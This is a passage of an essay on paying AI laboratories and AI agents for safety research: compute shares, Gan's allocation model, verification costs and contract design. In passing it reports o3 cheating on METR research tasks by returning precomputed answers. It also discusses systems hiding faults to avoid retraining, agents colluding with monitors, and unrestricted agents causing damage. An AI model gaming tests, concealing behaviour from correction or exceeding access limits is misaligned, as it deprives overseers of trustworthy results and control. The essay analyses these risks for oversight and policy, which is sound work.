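|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38bn | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, its AI model | Up to $0.64bn | Up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93bn | At least 66% |

Safety research is somewhere in the last row, and the filing's categories don't separate it from the rest.

A shared pool of chips also makes laboratories less willing to accept cost reimbursement. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, and links its revenue growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Extra safety research this month therefore has to take chips from other work. Tom's Hardware puts the company's second-quarter revenue at $2.08 for every dollar of computing, even though most of that computing served no paying customers. If the chips for £4m of extra safety research would have earned £8m from customers, a laboratory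 that is reimbursed only its £4m costs is £4m worse off. It may turn the contract down, or accept it and describe £4m of existing work as safety research.

### A sample week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's research AI systems perform, how well it oversees them and how it allocates computing. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, in one sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing for AI research and 12 per cent of the computing for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

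If that week was typical, and if the share filing counts research in the same way, 6 per cent would be about $360m over six months, and one percentage point would be about $59m. A £10m purchase, or roughly $13m, would move the published share by about a fifth of a percentage point. The government in the example therefore couldn't use the share to check whether it had bought anything.

The figure also depends on how work is classified. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and so calls its estimate conservative. If such work took another 10 per cent of research computing, a company that split it evenly would report 11 per cent for safety, and one that counted it all as safety would report 16 per cent, though both would be doing the same research as Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*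 notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A team of twenty theorists could do valuable work and barely appear in the figures.

A buyer can learn little about the year from a single week, since one large training run could change the proportions. If payment depended on the share, a laboratory that knew the sample week in advance could also move its safety experiments into that week.

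Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could make a purchase much easier to judge, for instance by reading the laboratory's research plan before the government makes an offer. However, they would often have to ask the researchers what an experiment was for, and a researcher can honestly name two purposes.

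Even if all computing were labelled correctly, the share spent on safety would measure what goes into safety research, not what comes out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mainly from tests of what models can do, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If AI tools doubled the pace of capability research and raised the pace of safety research by half, safety would fall behind even if its share of computing stayed at 6 per cent. The paper proposes tracking a range of measures, including the proportion of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour.

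### Who gives up the computing?

If a buyer obtains extra safety research, the computing power for it has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice for a single laboratory moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed. Half the computing power goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way.

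These are assumptions, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports results for a 25 per cent chance.

In the model, safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, because a laboratory learns from studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the computing that safety receives, so doubling the computing makes learning only about a fifth faster. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Under the main limit on lost services, customers could give up enough computing to raise safety's share from 5 to nearly 15 per cent, which would make learning about 36 per cent faster.

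The laboratory does even better by doing more of the safety research early, because the knowledge then protects against more of the later danger. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder case.

Taking the computing from capability research instead also delays dangerous capabilities. This gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but the laboratory spends longer at each level of danger. On balance, in the baseline, a unit of computing taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 per cent more than one taken from customers. But it also means the laboratory finishes later and so takes longer to turn its research chips over to customers. Taking the extra computing from customers now is cheaper if they could use all of those chips, while taking it from capability research is cheaper if they could use none.

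The answer also depends on the share of computing that capability research already uses. Gan finds that above 64 per cent, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it releases. He places Anthropic above that line because its accounts show at least 73 per cent of computing spending going to something other than paying customers. But that 73 per cent includes free access and safety research. Taking the 66 per cent in the table and removing 6 per cent of it for safety research leaves about 62 per cent, just below the line. Since the 66 per cent is itself a minimum, the true share could be on either side of the line.

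A government buying £4m of extra safety research would struggle to apply either answer. Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its computing and enforce the split, and that the laboratory has no aims of its own. Neither assumption holds for a buyer dealing with a laboratory that has shareholders and a single pool of chips. The contract could require the computing to come from capability research, but the laboratory could move chips from customers to safety research, later move others from customers to capability research, and still appear to have kept the contract.

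### When safety work improves the product

Some safety research is profitable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to align AI systems. It later helped make chatbots polite and useful enough to sell. A laboratory that cared nothing for safety would still have had good commercial reasons to fund that research.

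The next table compares three invented projects that each cost £10m.

| Project | Value to the laboratory's products | Smallest payment that gets it done |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions more reliably | £12m | Nothing |
| Detecting when a model misleads users | £7m | £3m |
| Testing for sabotage that only future models could carry out | Nothing | £10m |

A government that repaid the cost of all three would spend £30m when £13m would have been enough. It doesn't know the figures in the middle column, and the laboratory has a reason to understate them. Asking several laboratories to bid would help, but only if the government first sets the research question. If it lets each laboratory propose its own safety project and picks the cheapest, it will tend to choose the one closest to ordinary product development, because the laboratory proposing it needs the least money.

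Besides overpaying, another danger is that research that makes models safer may also help the laboratory build more powerful ones sooner, which economists call a spillover. Gan examines a regulator that must fix how the laboratory divides its computing before knowing how safety research works. He finds that the regulator loses little by committing early if it is unsure only how productive safety research will be. However productive the research is, a given split reduces service to customers by the same amount, so the regulator can choose from the same splits.

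Spillovers matter more in the model because they change the effects of each split. If safety research also speeds up capability research, better models reach customers sooner and make up for some of the service they lost, so the regulator could have set aside a larger share for safety. But the dangerous capabilities also arrive sooner, when less safety knowledge has accumulated to protect against them. A regulator that learns about the spillover beforehand may therefore choose quite a different split. Gan obtains this result by comparing a limited set of possible technologies, so it gives a reason to look for spillovers but does not measure their size.

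A buyer could pay for the research in stages and, after six months, ask an evaluator inside the laboratory whether the teams that train new models have started to use the project's methods. If they have, the laboratory should be willing to pay more of the remaining cost, and the buyer may want to reconsider the project altogether. However, the laboratory's researchers will expect the review and may wait until it is over to share their methods with colleagues.

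### Pledged and required shares

A laboratory can also promise a share of its computing to safety without any buyer. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent systems over the next four years. Because that amount was fixed, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing. If a company's computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model, it has 16 times as much after two years, and the pledged amount is then only 1.25 per cent of the total. OpenAI also didn't make clear whether the team would get its 20 per cent at once or, say, a quarter of it each year.

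In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which then disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing. Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that its computing had never come close to the pledged 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. Nobody outside the company had paid for the pledge or had a contractual right to inspect the figures. A buyer could make a similar promise much firmer by agreeing a monthly number of chip-hours and paying only after someone independent had confirmed that they were provided.

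Several groups would rather require AI laboratories to devote a share of their resources to safety than pay them for safety research. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. He also describes a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, which would set minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which model a laboratory may use for its own research, and cap the risk it may run each month.

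A minimum share partly avoids the problem of additionality, since the government doesn't pay for work that the laboratory would have done anyway. A 5 per cent minimum would change nothing at a laboratory that already devotes 6 per cent to safety, but it would cost the government nothing either. A 10 per cent minimum would require another four percentage points, and the burden would fall on the laboratory's customers and its capability research. However, the laboratory could make up those four points by counting experiments that serve both safety and capability research, as easily as it could under a contract.

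Requiring transparency helps because outside researchers can read the safety research and object if it looks like product development. It doesn't help with dangerous findings that the laboratory has good reason to keep secret. Monitoring the chips is a weaker check. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. Both kinds of research involve training and running models.

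IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a laboratory crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources out of that research and into either spreading existing AI more widely or research that makes further automation safer. This saves money if the thresholds are never crossed, and until then the laboratory can divide its resources as it chooses. But a laboratory would often be the first to know that it had crossed a threshold, and the prospect of having to move its chips gives it a reason to delay the measurement.

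### Hiring AI systems

Laboratories increasingly use AI systems to do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and Business Today reports that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work. Anthropic defines "led" as being able to complete most of a task from a brief instruction, with people overseeing the work. Outside funders can also hire such systems, either from the company that built the model or from a firm that uses it.

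A computer records how long an AI system ran and how much computing it used, so a buyer can verify the cost of its work far more easily than the time a professor spends on a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour.

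Verifying usage doesn't show that it was necessary. A company that sells access to its own model and charges by usage earns more when the model works for longer. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If a research contract had the same margin, each extra pound on the bill would add about 85p to the developer's profit, compared with 8p for each pound of cost under the cost-plus-percentage contract discussed earlier. A firm that rents the model and does the research for a fixed price has the opposite incentive, and may use a cheaper model or stop too soon. The buyer can limit overuse by capping usage, but skimping is harder to prevent because that again depends on whether the buyer can recognise poor work.

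In Anthropic's demonstration, good work was easy to recognise because the agents had to close a performance gap, and anyone could calculate how much of it they had closed. They closed 97 per cent of the gap, while two human researchers working for a week closed 23 per cent. That is an impressive result for $18,000, although the comparison favours the agents, whose 800 hours were ten times what two people would normally work in a week. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. For a funder, the greater limitation is that much alignment research has no score. If the nine agents had been asked to explain how a model represents what it believes, someone would have had to read their explanations and decide whether they were true.

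### Cheap reports and expensive readers

Suppose an operator's agents can produce a research report for £200, and one report in ten contains a real finding. Checking each report takes an expert a day and costs £800.

| | Cost of producing 100 reports | Cost of checking them | Cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | £20,000 | £80,000 | £10,000 |
| Reports cost half as much | £10,000 | £80,000 | £9,000 |
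| Checking costs half as much | £20,000 | £40,000 | £6,000 |
| Twice as many reports contain a real finding | £20,000 | £80,000 | £5,000 |

This funder spends most of its money on people who read the results, so cheaper AI research hardly helps it. The table also assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. If she approves 90 per cent of the 10 real findings and 10 per cent of the 90 others, she approves nine of each, so half of what she approves is wrong.

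The operator of an AI system can exploit an expert reviewer's mistakes far more cheaply than a human researcher could. If each idea that passes review earns a bonus, submitting ideas known to be bad can be profitable, and an operator could submit thousands of them. A submission fee that covered the expert's time would discourage this, although a small honest group might be unable to pay it in advance.

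A system can also exploit the test without the operator intending it. In 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR could detect this kind of cheating because it had written the tasks and could inspect what the model did. A funder that receives only the final program and its score might never find out.

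Because experts are expensive, the funder will be tempted to have other AI systems do the checking. If each of two systems misses 10 per cent of the flawed reports and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the flawed reports get past both. If the two are copies of the same model, they may miss exactly the same reports, in which case the second check adds nothing. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the institute's list of research it would like to see, asks what independence between AI models has to mean for such arrangements to work, and how to stop agents from colluding with the system that monitors them. Until there are good answers, a funder should at least use a checker from a different developer and have a person check a random sample of the reports it approves.

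### Payment that never reaches the researcher

When a foundation promises a bonus for research by an AI system, the money goes to the system's operator, who may respond by choosing a better model, writing clearer instructions or checking the results more carefully. A human researcher can decide whether a bonus is worth a month of tedious work, but an AI system behaves as its training and instructions lead it to behave, whatever the terms of the contract.

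This makes the operator's responsibility for the results more important. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper and to write its calibration and simulation code. He states that he checked all the output and is responsible for the content. A research contract can require the same of an operator and name the person who must check the output. That person has a reputation to lose, and the foundation can refuse to hire her again.

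Training shapes an AI system's behaviour partly as pay shapes an employee's, but the developer usually controls it, not the buyer. AISI points out that ordinary economics treats people's aims as fixed when the contract changes, whereas a developer can alter a system's aims through further training in response to what the system has done. A system that can anticipate this may have an incentive to avoid being altered by hiding whatever the developer would want to correct.

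AI systems may also find ways of working that no one anticipated when the parties signed the contract. Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) addresses a similar problem with human contractors. The buyer knows only some of the methods a contractor could use and wants the contract with the highest worst-case payoff. The best choice is a linear contract, which gives the contractor a fixed share of the value it produces.

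Suppose the buyer offers the contractor half the value of the results, and the contractor knows a method that costs it £25,000 and produces results worth £100,000 on average. This method would earn the contractor an average profit of £25,000, so it will use a different method only if that earns at least as much. Its half of the results must then be worth at least £25,000 on average. The buyer's half is worth the same, even if the buyer has never heard of the method the contractor chooses. A bonus for passing a test offers no such guarantee, because the contractor may find a cheap way to pass with worthless results.

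As AISI notes, the argument assumes that the contractor can't severely harm the buyer. In Carroll's model, the worst outcome is worthless results. Suppose that an operator could, at no extra cost, let its AI system work without the usual restrictions on what it may access. There is a 95 per cent chance that the results are worth £120,000 and a 5 per cent chance that the system does £5m of damage. If the operator is a small company that can't pay for the damage, it expects to gain £57,000, more than twice what it would gain from the known method. The buyer expects to lose £193,000. Changing the operator's share of the value won't fix this, because the operator still bears none of the damage.

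Requiring the operator to insure against the whole £5m loss would help. If the insurer knew about the risk, it would have to charge a premium of about £250,000, which would make the reckless method unprofitable. But the insurer might not know about the risk, and neither might the operator, which may not have foreseen what its system would do.

The buyer can instead limit what the system can do. Suppose restrictions halve the value of successful results to £60,000 but reduce the chance of the damage to 1 in 1,000. After allowing for the damage, the results are then worth about £55,000 on average, compared with an average loss of £136,000 without the restrictions. With milder risks, the restrictions could easily cost more than they save. AISI lists this trade-off between preventing harm and keeping a model useful as an open problem.

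Anthropic's own figures give some idea of the supervision involved. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that the company screened every action before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions in a month, or about one in 47,000. Business Today adds that a second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and that about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm, or how many harmful ones both systems missed. A foundation that hires AI researchers through a small operator should ask who does this screening and expect to pay for it as part of the research.
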